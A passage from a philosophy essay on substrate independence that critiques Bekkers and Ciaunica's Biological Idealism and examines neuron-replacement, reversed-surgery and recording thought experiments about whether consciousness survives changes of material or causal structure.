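Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject substrate independence on quite different grounds. They mainly ask whether it would be wrong to unplug a machine that begged to stay on, and answer with a view they call Biological Idealism, which holds that experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. They compare a conscious subject to a whirlpool in an ocean, and a living body to what the whirlpool looks like to others. A body can be the appearance of a subject only if it is *autopoietic*, meaning it continually produces its own components and boundary. A body needn't be carbon-based to meet this condition, but the chips in the replacement case don't meet it.

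So each chip cuts off part of the subject, and his experience fades while his behavior stays perfect. Bekkers and Ciaunica suggest that he might feel increasingly detached, with his thoughts seeming mechanical or foreign, until only an automaton is left.

Bekkers and Ciaunica answer the sorites version of the argument, but Chalmers asks what the subject would believe while his experience faded. If he believes that his thoughts have become foreign, his case raises the same difficulty as that of Searle's patient, since nothing in his brain could support the new belief. If he believes that everything is normal, he is in the same position as Joe, and Bekkers and Ciaunica don't explain his mistake.

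They also say their view is falsifiable, because a subject whose behavior and reports stayed the same would count as evidence against it. But they predict that behavior will stay perfect, and reports are a kind of behavior, so they have to give up either the prediction or the test.

They cite artificial limbs as partial support. Between 90 and 98 percent of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user described a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial leg sends the brain different signals from a living one, which would explain why users notice the difference. If a chip had exactly the same effects as a neuron, the subject would have no difference to notice. If there are good independent reasons for idealism, it may justify expecting the subject's experience to fade, but the replacement case doesn't provide those reasons.

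### Running the method in both directions

A surgeon could also reverse Chalmers's series by keeping the material and removing the causal links. She could leave each neuron alive, cut it off from its neighbors, and use an electrode to make it fire at the times given in a recording. As long as the scene matched the recording, the person would say what he would have said without the surgery.

If experience survived both operations, it would depend on neither the material nor the causal links. It could then depend on little except the order of events, which a mileage counter can match with suitable labels, whatever the order is. So anyone who doesn't want to attribute experience to nearly everything has to say that at least one of the operations destroys it.

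A defender of substrate independence can say that the electrodes destroy consciousness because they change how the brain would respond to a different scene, but an opponent can also say that chips destroy it because they aren't alive. The step-by-step method counts against substrate independence to the extent that the defender's reason is no better than the opponent's.

The defender's reason is somewhat better, because a brain that can't respond to a different scene has lost part of what people ordinarily mean by perceiving and thinking. But it is still hard to believe that what a person feels now could depend on how their brain would respond to a scene that never appears.

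A real experiment would have trouble showing whether a person's experience depends on what his inactive neurons could have done. If a surgeon briefly silenced some neurons that weren't going to fire anyway, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before, so the person would report no change either way.

Another way to break the tie is to check whether each intuition survives a change that neither side thinks important, such as a change of speed. If the clerk's three million years of work were compressed into a second, the paper would be a blur, the system would converse about the game, and many people would be less sure that it felt nothing. A recording can't answer new questions at any speed. So a defender has some reason to accept that the clerk's system is conscious and to deny that the recording is. But if he denies that the recording is conscious, he has to accept that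 there could be someone like the man in the bottom row of the table, who is rational, pays attention, and is sure that he sees bright red, although he sees nothing at all.
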